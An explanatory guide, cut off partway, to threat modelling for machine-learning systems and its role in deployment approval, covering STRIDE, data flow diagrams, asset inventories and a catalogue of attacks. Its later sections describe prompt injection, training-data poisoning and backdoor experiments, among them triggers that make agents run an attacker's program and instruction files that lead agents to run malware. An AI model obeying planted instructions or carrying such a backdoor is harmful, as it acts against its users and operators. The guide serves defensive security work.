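# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems and its use in deployment approval

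## What threat modelling is and who grants approval

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. The resulting threat model is a record of the system's parts, what could go wrong with them, and the measures its makers took in response. Microsoft wrote down its first method for ordinary software in 1999, and engineers now apply the same family of methods to machine-learning systems. Engineers read the threat model, as do the people who must decide whether the system may be sold or put into use.

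The usual argument for doing the work early is cost. Adam Shostack, who once ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, likens it to a carpenter's rule of measuring twice and cutting once. A late change to a file format or an interface forces changes in all the software that relies on it, Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, points out, and by then the team has fewer choices and more to quarrel about. Shostack organises the work around four questions:

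1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, usually by drawing it.
2. "What can go wrong?" The team looks for threats to each part of the drawing.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team chooses a response to every threat it found.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks its own analysis and the fixes that followed.

Shostack settled on this wording between 2006 and 2014 and objects when people paraphrase it. "Working on" keeps attention on the part now under construction, which is still easy to change, while "building" would invite a team to reopen the whole product. Executives as well as security specialists can answer "What can go wrong?", and the wording avoids a debate about what counts as a threat. The third question allows for responses other than fixing the problem, since a team may also remove the feature, pass the risk to someone else, or accept it.

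The fourth question began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we file and fix the bugs?) and grew to cover whether the effort was worth it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens the wording to "a good enough job". Neither version includes a way to measure the answer. Four Microsoft engineers, including Hernan and Lambert, acknowledged in *Threat Modeling* (2006) that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve a system based on one.

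### The basic terms, with an example

Hernan and colleagues use the example of an imaginary company, Fabrikam, that wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople's laptops, analyse them on a central server and produce weekly reports. This ordinary example is enough to define the terms.

An asset is anything in or around the system whose theft, alteration or loss would matter. Fabrikam's assets include the sales database and the accounting files, as well as the list of salespeople, which would interest a competitor.

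*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft paper, is the source for the next three terms. A threat is something that could happen, through malice or accident, and harm the system, such as someone changing sales figures as they are sent to the server. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible, such as a connection with no check that data arrived unaltered. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit the weakness. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) notes that some security people use "threat" to mean the attacker, so a reader should check which meaning a document uses.

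The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could put something into the system or get something out. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also includes points where an attacker could "cause an effect on" the system. At Fabrikam, the attack surface includes the internet connection that receives the files, the source of the list of salespeople, and the outgoing reports.

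A trust boundary is a line in the system diagram where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Fabrikam's trust boundary runs between the laptops and the server. The company may have written the program on the laptop, but an attacker is "under no obligation to use your tools", as Hernan and colleagues put it, and can send the server anything. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* therefore advises that developers may need to check or block data that crosses a trust boundary.

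Hernan and colleagues recommend looking hardest at the exposed connection, then returning to the one inside the boundary. They sympathise with both an imagined theorist, who says everything inside the boundary is trusted by definition, and an imagined practitioner, who says anything can fail. They return to the internal connection because the boundary may be in the wrong place. If the analysis database turns out to be on a separate machine, the "internal" connection is about as exposed as the others.

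A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a threat, such as a login for the sales force or a log of every submission. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and NIST's entry for *residual risk* uses the term in the same sense. For example, a salesperson with a valid login can still send in false figures. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk, and much of the later discussion of approval is about who decides.

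### Data flow diagrams, STRIDE and attack trees

Engineers commonly answer the first of Shostack's questions with a data flow diagram, a drawing of how data moves through a system. Software designers drew such diagrams in the 1970s. Shostack + Associates' *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* describes trust boundaries as a later and critical addition. The notation has five symbols: a rectangle for a person or system outside the maker's control, a rounded rectangle (formerly a circle) for a running program, parallel lines for stored data, an arrow for data in motion, and a dashed outline for a trust boundary. Microsoft chose the format because it is easy to learn and because many attacks travel with the data. Its diagrams typically had 10 to 150 elements.

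Drawing the diagram can expose a gap. The first Fabrikam sketch showed data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned any readers. They are in scope for security because anyone who reads the database could leak it, though a designer might have called them out of scope.

STRIDE, a six-part checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced in their 1999 paper, is the best-known aid for identifying what can go wrong. Each letter stands for a kind of threat, and each threat breaks a property that the system should have. According to Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), Microsoft gave the list to its developers because it had been asking them to brainstorm, and brainstorming went better with some structure. The examples below adapt the Fabrikam case.

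| Threat | Property it breaks | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | Another company's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters sales figures in transit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
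| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making the system slow or unusable | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining powers one should not have | An outsider gets the server to run the outsider's own code |

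An analyst applies the list to each element of the diagram in turn. A process can face all six threats. The analyst checks data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. If a data store holds logs, the analyst also checks it for repudiation, because someone who deletes a log can then deny what it recorded. These pairings came from an unpublished Microsoft analysis of known software flaws, and Shostack made "no claim of universal applicability" for them in 2008. Practitioners have since written variants for AI systems.

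Sources disagree somewhat about how far the STRIDE checklist goes. Microsoft's guidance warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Shostack had already found that advice meaningless to many engineers, who were also reluctant to admit it, and compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. Both points seem right, since a checklist gives non-experts somewhere to start but cannot supply an expert's suspicion. A deeper gap is that, as Hernan and colleagues concede, nobody can yet show that parts that are individually safe from spoofing stay safe when combined into a larger system.

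An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each broken down in turn. The idea goes back at least to a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) made it widely known. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have arranged a faulty installation beforehand. These are OR branches, since any one will do. Eavesdropping, one way of learning the combination, is an AND branch because the thief has to listen in *and* get the owner to say the combination aloud. Analysts can attach costs or other values to the branches and calculate which route is easiest.

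The relevant branches of an attack tree depend on the attacker. Schneier remarks that bored graduate students probably won't bribe anyone but organised criminals might, so a branch that relies on bribery matters only for some attackers. An attack tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong weakness. Users of the email encryption program PGP argued about the length of its keys, but Schneier's tree showed much easier ways to get the same messages, such as recording the victim's keystrokes.

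### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples, called the training data. Inference is running the trained model on new input. The weights and the training data are both assets. The training data is also part of the attack surface, because anyone who can change it can change the model.

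That last point led Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), four Microsoft engineers and researchers, to redraw the usual trust boundary. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier, and to ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Poisoning means corrupting training data or a model so that the model later behaves wrongly. In one example, a company trains a model on oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can then feed the model any prices they choose. Marshall and colleagues also insisted that the older threats still matter, since an intruder who can get into the server has little need for attacks specific to machine learning.

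Language models take in text and produce text. The input usually combines the developer's instructions and the user's request in one stream, often with passages that other software has looked up in a collection of documents (retrieval). The model can't reliably tell an instruction from quoted material, so a sentence planted in a document can work as a command, which is called prompt injection. An agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as searching a database, running code or sending email.

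Suppose Fabrikam uses a language model to produce the weekly report. The comment field in a salesperson's file used to be inert data, but now the model may follow its text as an instruction. If the model can also send email, a single comment could make it send the sales figures outside the company. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy, writing for Shostack's firm, argues that the four questions still organise the analysis, but grants that boundaries are harder to define when a prompt can get past traditional validation.

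### Three meanings of "threat model"

Shostack noticed in 2008 that "what's your threat model?" and "can I see your threat model analysis?" are requests for different things. In AI, "threat model" now has at least three meanings, and people in the same meeting may be using different ones.

To a security engineer, a threat model is the record described so far, which covers the whole system with its threats and controls. Academic researchers usually mean a few sentences near the start of a paper that specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. For example, the attacker might want the model to misread a stop sign, know nothing about the model's weights, and be able to submit a thousand images. These assumptions make an experiment interpretable but also limit what it can prove. A defence that works against that attacker may be useless against one who can edit the training data.

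AI companies also use the term for an account of how a model could lead to serious harm. The account might describe a person without scientific training who uses a model's advice to make a biological weapon, and set out which steps the model would have to help with. This attacker may be a paying customer who doesn't need to break into any system. An engineer can miss this person by assuming that "all authenticated users have benign intent", which Microsoft tells developers to question. A careful account of weapons misuse can just as easily leave out who can read the customers' files.

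An approver who receives a document headed "threat model" should therefore find out first which of these it is.

### Four kinds of approval

The strictest kind of approval is a regulator's authorisation, without which the maker may not sell the product. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must clear or approve many medical devices before they reach the market. Its reviewers did not build the device, and Shostack notes in a paper on power and threat modelling that people outside a system's development have different information, skills and choices from its creators. A regulator therefore needs a diagram that reviewers can understand without its author's help, and documents that trace each threat to a control and each control to a test. It also needs an explanation of how a security failure could cause an injury, which a software team may never have had to provide.

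In other settings, an official of the organisation that will run the system accepts the risk. US federal agencies call this an authorisation to operate, and NIST guidance requires a valid one for a system to start or keep running. Under the definition in NIST's *security authorization (to operate)*, a senior official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. Above all, this official needs to know what the residual risk means for the agency's own work. The official also needs to know the assumptions the makers relied on, because a system designed for a closed network faces different risks on the internet. The makers can't decide alone whether the risk is acceptable because, as Hernan and colleagues warn, the further they are from the customer, the harder it is to know what risk the customer will tolerate.

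For many products in the European Union, the maker checks the product against the law's requirements and signs a declaration that it meets them. This leaves the judgment to the party that profits from the sale. For some products, an outside body has to perform the check, which is called a conformity assessment. Whoever signs needs a record that shows which threats and controls correspond to each legal requirement, and that will stand up if an authority asks for it years later. The signer may be tempted to write that record only to satisfy the requirements and neglect the product itself. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance" first among its values.

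Finally, a company decides internally whether to release what it has built. This may be the only approval needed, if no law requires another, or it may come before a regulator's decision. Managers can release the system, restrict who may use it, add controls, delay it, or drop it. To choose, they need to know which threats remain open, how bad the worst would be, and what it would take to close each one. For a powerful AI model, they need the account of serious harm as well as the engineer's record. They need both while the design can still change, because if they get the threat model only a week before launch, they can do little except decide whether to accept the risk.

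## Drawing the system and listing what needs protecting

Answering Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", takes five steps: fixing the scope, drawing the data flows, marking the trust boundaries, listing the assets and writing down the assumptions. Some steps usually need repeating, because listing the assets often reveals a data store or supplier missing from the drawing.

### Fixing the scope

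The scope depends first on where the model comes from. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) distinguishes organisations that send data to a model another company runs, those that install a model another company trained, and those that train and run their own. No Starch Press's *Practical AI Security* likewise contrasts a start-up that builds on access to GPT models with a multinational that sells AI products to clients with strict compliance requirements. The start-up's diagram may show the model only as an external service, while a company that trains its own model has to start its diagram from the raw data.

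The next choice is whether to draw the model's whole life cycle or only the running system. A team that trains or retrains a model needs to draw the whole life cycle, because the training data is part of its attack surface. A team that only runs a bought-in model can draw the running system and record the rest as assumptions, but it should still list the training data as an asset. The weights partly memorise that data, as Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI*, so someone who can only query the model may learn about training records even though they were never installed with it.

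The scope should also state whether training and inference happen in one place or on many machines. In federated learning, for example, participants train on their own data and send only changes to the weights to a central server. The raw data stays off the server, but every participant can influence the model. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, compared such arrangements and found that none was better for security overall, because each trades off security, privacy and performance differently.

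### Drawing the machine-learning parts

The five symbols of an ordinary data flow diagram are enough to draw a machine-learning system. The choice of symbol matters because STRIDE pairs each symbol with different threats.

| Part | How to draw it | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | A process for each stage | Who supplies the data and who labels it |
| Model registry, which holds finished models and their version history | Data store | Who can replace a model |
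| Weights | Contents of the registry, then a data flow to the machine that runs the model | Every copy |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a language model | Data store with a flow into the model's input | Who can edit it |
| Retrieval store | Data store, plus a process that indexes new documents | Who can add a document |
| Tool credentials | Data store | Which programs can read them |
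| Logs | Data store | Who can delete entries |
| Human reviewers | Outside party with flows in both directions | What they see and what they can change |

The diagram for a language model also needs a process that is easy to omit, the software that merges the system prompt, the user's request and any outside material into the model's single stream of input. *Silent Egress* (2026) calls this software the context composer. Nothing in the diagram can separate the sources after they are merged, so each arrow into the composer needs its own label.

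The diagram also needs to show what writes to an agent's memory. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system in which the host program and the agent both write to memory, and a retrieval step copies entries into later prompts. A diagram with only an arrow from memory to agent would miss the agent's own writes, which can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next.

### A healthcare example

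Jaal and Bahsi diagrammed a system that monitors patients at home. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app relays the readings to a central system at the medical institution. The central system queries a model and passes the predictions to doctors and patients. The diagram has two outside parties, ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Four of the processes, one store and nine flows belong to machine learning.

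Jaal and Bahsi's main decision was to draw the model registry as a data store. Two earlier published diagrams had shown the model as an external entity, which STRIDE pairs only with spoofing and repudiation. An analyst using those diagrams would not be prompted to ask whether someone could replace or steal the model. STRIDE does pair data stores with tampering and information disclosure, and Jaal and Bahsi recorded both threats for the registry.

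Their choice leaves a different gap. In the diagram, the central system sends queries to the registry and gets predictions back, but the registry is a store and can't compute anything, so some program must be running the model. The diagram has no process for that program, so the checklist omits spoofing and elevation of privilege against it. It would be better to draw a store for the saved models and a process for the running one. One of the four experts who reviewed the work suggested a similar split, with separate elements for the deployed model and older versions.

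The analysis found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts: ten to data flows, three to the store and five to processes. Eight were specific to machine learning and the other ten were conventional. The four reviewers, whom the authors found through their professional networks, agreed that the threats were relevant but said that others were missing, including insiders, human error and backdoors. Nobody analysed the same system from a different diagram, so we can't tell from the count of 18 how much the diagram itself contributed.

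### Marking the trust boundaries

Three of the six boundaries in the healthcare diagram surround machine-learning parts: data engineering, model development and model operation. Labelled data crosses a boundary on its way to training because different teams may handle it and attackers have good reason to want it. The trained model stays inside one boundary as it moves from training to tuning, so Jaal and Bahsi assumed that the organisation's procedures protect that flow and did not examine it. The US Food and Drug Administration advises makers of medical devices to assume a hostile network, which would bring the flow back into the analysis.

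For agents, *ToolMinimize* (2026) sets out three boundaries:

- between user and agent, which it treats as trusted
- between agent and tool, which it treats as semi-trusted, because another company with its own data policies may run the tool
- between agents, where trust varies, because the user agreed only to the first agent's practices

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) puts user input on the untrusted side instead. Dehghantanha counts users among the possible attackers, whereas *ToolMinimize* is about keeping the user's data private. A boundary's label should therefore identify who needs protecting and from whom.

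Dehghantanha also lists the weights and system prompt among the components on which the whole system's security depends, but treats the model's output as code from an untrusted author. These positions are consistent because the weights need protection from alteration, and even unaltered weights can produce a harmful command. The diagram therefore needs a boundary around the stored weights and another where the model's output reaches a tool.

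### Listing the assets

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) sorts assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. It describes eight data assets, six model assets and four artefacts in detail. The table arranges the data and model assets by the stage at which each mainly enters the life cycle.

| Stage | Data assets | Model assets |
|---|---|---|
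| Requirements analysis | Requirements | None |
| Data management | Raw data; pre-processed data | Pre-processing algorithms |
| Model learning | Labelled data; validation data, which helps decide when to stop training | Learning algorithms; model parameters, such as weights; trained model |
| Model tuning | Augmented data, which adds altered or synthetic examples | Hyper-parameters, the settings that control training |
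| Model deployment | Inferences, the model's results | Deployed model |
| Model maintenance | Held-out test cases for checking the model in use | None added |

The four artefacts are the model's architecture, its hardware design, the definitions of its data formats, and learned indexes, which are small models that locate records in a database.

Listing raw and labelled data separately matters in Mauri and Damiani's example, a system that predicts equipment failures at solar-power plants. Cards at the power stations sign the sensor readings, so an attacker can't easily insert readings from elsewhere. The company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't cover them. A single entry for "training data" could have hidden this difference in protection.

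Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel drew up a newer inventory with language models and agents in mind. It lists eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyper-parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, and validation or monitoring results. Inputs include system prompts, retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools and whatever those tools return. Outputs include requests for a tool to act.

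None of the 18 items that Mauri and Damiani detail covers a system prompt or a tool description, while the Intel inventory has no type for requirements or hardware design. Mauri and Damiani's older list is still a good guide for a model that a company trains to make predictions from its own data, but the Intel list is the better starting point for anything that takes prompts.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also record which assets depend on which. For example, someone who can rewrite the training data can influence the model, and someone who can rewrite a tool's description can add text to the prompt without being able to read the rest of it. Recording these links lets a team examine just its own assets and pass the result to the next team.

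Neither inventory lists credentials separately, but *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists passwords, tokens and keys alongside datasets, models, software, storage, computing hardware and the network. *Agentao* (2026) adds an agent's memory, the integrity of tool results, and audit logs.

The list should also include where each asset is stored. According to *MalTool* (2026), an agent's credentials, memory and knowledge base often sit in one file system, and a tool that the user installs inherits the agent's access to all of them. In that case, a diagram showing three separate stores would be misleading.

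An asset's value depends on its owner. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a worked example from 2020, covers a small model that recognises pictures of huskies. Its asset list includes the images and the model, as well as a programming notebook, a search-service key and remote-login keys. The author accepted theft of the model as a low risk, because only an upload limit had stopped them from publishing its weights. A company that sells access to its model would put the same threat near the top of its list.

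### How much detail to draw

Adding boxes to the diagram creates more threats to review. A Microsoft tool generated 96 threats from the husky diagram, many of them repetitive, and Embrace The Red reports that engineers often complain about the noise. But a diagram with too few boxes can hide parts of the system that could be attacked. Jaal and Bahsi drew all of data engineering as one process and left out the people who label the data, though they acknowledged that labelling adds attack surface. They drew training and tuning separately because different teams and machines may do them.

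For the same reason, a box should, as a general rule, be split if its parts involve different people, machines or permissions, or if a control covers only some of them, as with the solar company's signed readings and unsigned labels.

### Bought-in models and written assumptions

The buyer of a finished model usually can't see what data went into it, how the supplier tested it, or who at the supplier could alter it. If the supplier also runs the model, the buyer may not know who can read the prompts or when a new version replaces the old one. An AI bill of materials, a structured inventory of a system's components, is a useful start, but it doesn't show how well the supplier protects those components.

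Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ask buyers to quantify and justify their assumptions about such parts. Their scale of what an attacker could do to an asset runs from rewriting all of it, through adding material without being able to read the rest, down to only observing whether and how often the system uses it. "The supplier is secure" is too vague to check, so a buyer might instead write "Outsiders can add to the training data, because the supplier collects public web pages, but cannot rewrite the weights", which is specific enough to dispute.

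Suppose Fabrikam, the imaginary company with the sales reports, rents a language model to write them. Its record might include these entries:

| Assumption | Basis | If it is false | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot rewrite the weights | Supplier's security audit | Reports could be wrong with no sign of intrusion at Fabrikam | After each audit |
| The supplier does not keep prompts | Contract | Copies of the sales figures exist outside Fabrikam's control | When the contract changes |
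| The model may obey an instruction in a comment field | Known weakness of language models | Fabrikam has restricted the model more than it needed to | When the model gets a new tool |

The last entry follows Dehghantanha, who advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Errors in pessimistic assumptions like this one have less serious consequences than errors in optimistic ones, so the optimistic assumptions need an owner and a review date.

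The record should also include assumptions about one's own system. Embrace The Red listed the threat of users uploading wrongly labelled images, then noted that the system does not learn from uploads. If that changes, the note shows which threat to reconsider.

### Common errors

Some diagrams have no trust boundaries. In the method that Jaal and Bahsi used, an analyst skips any element that exchanges nothing across a boundary, so a diagram without boundaries can produce a misleadingly short list of threats. An analyst can catch this by naming who controls each end of every arrow. If the names differ and no dashed line separates the two ends, a boundary is missing.

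Another error is to draw the model as one trusted box, with an arrow marked "prompt" going in and one marked "response" coming out. The reviewer should trace each part of the prompt to whoever could have written it, then follow the response to whatever acts on it. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant whose input can include a stranger's project notes and whose output can go straight to a command line, neither of which the single box would show.

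A missing retraining loop is harder to see because the diagram looks complete without it. Mauri and Damiani's life cycle ends with monitoring the model and retraining it when needed. In the healthcare diagram, none of the nine machine-learning flows leads from performance monitoring back to data engineering or training, so the drawing doesn't show what happens after monitoring finds a problem. The sign of a missing loop is a process that receives data but sends nothing useful onward, much like the Fabrikam database that nobody read. Asking the engineers what last changed the model, and where the data for that change came from, should reveal the missing arrows.

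Teams also leave test environments off the diagram because customers never use them. These environments may still hold real weights, real data and working credentials, often with looser access controls. In the husky example, Embrace The Red included the experimentation environment and noted that an intruder there could download the model file. A reviewer can ask for a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights or a valid key, and compare it with the diagram.

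## The attacks an AI system's threat model should cover

Once a team has the diagram and the list of assets, it can ask what could go wrong with each part. STRIDE helps, but an engineer who has never heard of membership inference is unlikely to think of it on reading "information disclosure". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, gives standard names and identifiers to attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The current edition is from March 2025. NIST has since noted an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, so anyone copying identifiers from it should check the correction.

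The taxonomy does not cover conventional break-ins, which are covered by other lists, so a threat model based on it alone would omit the theft of a server password. Makers of medical devices also have to consider the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-related threats.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Asset hit | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | A way to add or change training examples | Training data, then the model | NISTAML.013, .023, .024 |
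| Tampering through a supplier | Control of a model, library or training code that the team uses | Model | NISTAML.051 |
| Theft of weights | Access to any stored copy | Weights | None (conventional intrusion) |
| Evasion | Control of an input | The model's results | NISTAML.022 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | Ability to send queries | Model | NISTAML.031 |
| Membership inference (learning whether a record was in the training data) | Queries and a record to test | Training data | NISTAML.033 |
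| Model inversion (reconstructing what the training data looked like) | Queries or the weights | Training data | NISTAML.032 |
| Direct prompt injection | Use of the system | System prompt, limits on output | NISTAML.018 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of something the model reads | Outputs and user data | NISTAML.015 |
| Misuse of an agent's permissions | A way to steer the agent | Connected accounts, files and tools | NISTAML.039 |
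| Exhaustion of computing resources | Ability to send queries | Computing time and money | NISTAML.014 |

### Poisoning the training data

Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. Changes to the model's answers on a few chosen inputs are harder to notice, and so are backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

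Attackers can sometimes gain access to training data cheaply. Developers of large models collect text from all over the web, and some published datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy a domain on such a list and replace its contents. Attackers also don't always need to control the labels. In malware detection, for example, outsiders can submit files that antivirus software then labels.

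Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a bigger dataset is more text for an attacker to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage was the right measure. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model saw about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.

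The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models. They then compared the perplexity of each model's text, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

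With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size and increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The number was also the main factor in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

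Developers therefore can't dismiss poisoning just because their datasets are large. But 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

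In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in the victim's own request, 92.7% of test prompts made the largest model produce the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

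The two experiments used very different amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of the data took 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents. When they poisoned only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, their largest model still issued the command some of the time. So a backdoor can survive clean training, but nobody has shown how many documents it would take to plant a reliable one in a large commercial agent.

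The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe were simpler. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Both systems kept learning after release, so a diagram that omits the retraining loop can leave out the easiest place to poison a model.

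### Tampered models, libraries and data from suppliers

An attacker can also tamper with a pre-trained model or software library that the team gets from elsewhere. The model may contain a backdoor, and researchers have shown that some backdoors survive both the team's fine-tuning and additional safety training. The team can't inspect the weights for a backdoor the way a programmer can read source code. A tampered library can do damage without changing the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the attacker made a model less accurate on chosen categories by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

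Even a test of the supplier's model may miss the problem if the team then compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built language models that look harmless at full precision and become harmful after a widely used form of compression. The team therefore needs to test the version it will run.

In federated learning, every participant is in effect a supplier. An attacker usually needs to control a large share of the participants to ruin the shared model's accuracy, but fewer to plant a backdoor. The backdoor tends to fade if those participants stop contributing.

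Among the real incidents in the NIST taxonomy, the closest to a supply-chain attack happened at VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspected malware. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular sharing platform, and the family was then misclassified. The attacker did not need to break into the classifier's training system, because that system took its data from a source open to anyone.

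Agents have added instruction files to the supply chain. Many coding agents check a project for a file named AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for working on that project. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that such a file could lead agents to run malware. These files belong in the inventory alongside the libraries, because developers who would never run a program from an unknown source may still let an agent read instructions from one.

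### Theft of weights

A model's weights are files, so a thief can copy them without disturbing the original. An outsider may get in with a stolen password or through a badly configured storage service, while an employee may already have access. How hard the theft is depends on the least protected copy, which may be in a test environment.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model for free, without query limits or monitoring by the company, and can train it further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The thief can also study the weights to design better attacks on the original model, which the company still runs for customers. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box", and one that relies only on sending inputs and seeing answers "black-box".

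### Evasion

Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. It works because models often rely on features that people don't notice or use. A change too small for a person to see can alter the category a model assigns to an image, and a few black and white stickers on a road sign have caused classifiers to misidentify it.

Keeping a model's weights secret makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which change to an input will work best. Black-box attackers can find a change that works by trial and error, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also train a substitute model and attack that first, since an input that fools one model often fools another.

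Real attackers often use much cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Some involved masks or deepfakes, and others involved pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

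Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found about 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the best change. The sample can't show how many pages fooled the detector completely, because those would not have been marked uncertain. A threat model that defines evasion only as invisible changes to pixels would miss disguises such as wigs.

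### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who sends enough queries can use the answers to train an imitation of the model or work out facts about it. Researchers first did this to fairly simple models on commercial prediction services. Recovering an exact copy is impossible in general, and even guaranteeing a copy that always gives the same answers can take an impractical amount of computing, but an imitation can be useful without matching every answer.

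The clearest result for large language models in the NIST taxonomy comes from researchers who queried commercial models. They worked out the unpublished width of the models' internal layers and recovered most of the information in one layer, which falls far short of stealing a whole model. The risk is higher for a small model whose value lies in a narrow set of predictions, because each answer reveals a larger part of what the owner is selling.

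Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around query limits and checks for suspicious queries. It is also hard to tell a good customer from someone who is patiently copying the model.

### Recovering training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, a "yes" reveals a diagnosis. The attack works because training reduces the model's error on the examples it sees. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the error on the record and guesses "member" if

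error on the record < average error on the training data.

In more elaborate versions, the attacker trains "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it, and learns how their answers differ. This can require thousands of models, although newer methods need far fewer.

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Against a face-recognition model, this might produce a typical face for one category, which resembles the training images but isn't one of them. Researchers have also recovered actual training examples, but under demanding conditions. One method assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the dataset, and others need the model's weights. When a threat model lists "inversion" as possible or impossible, a reviewer should therefore ask which of these results the term refers to.

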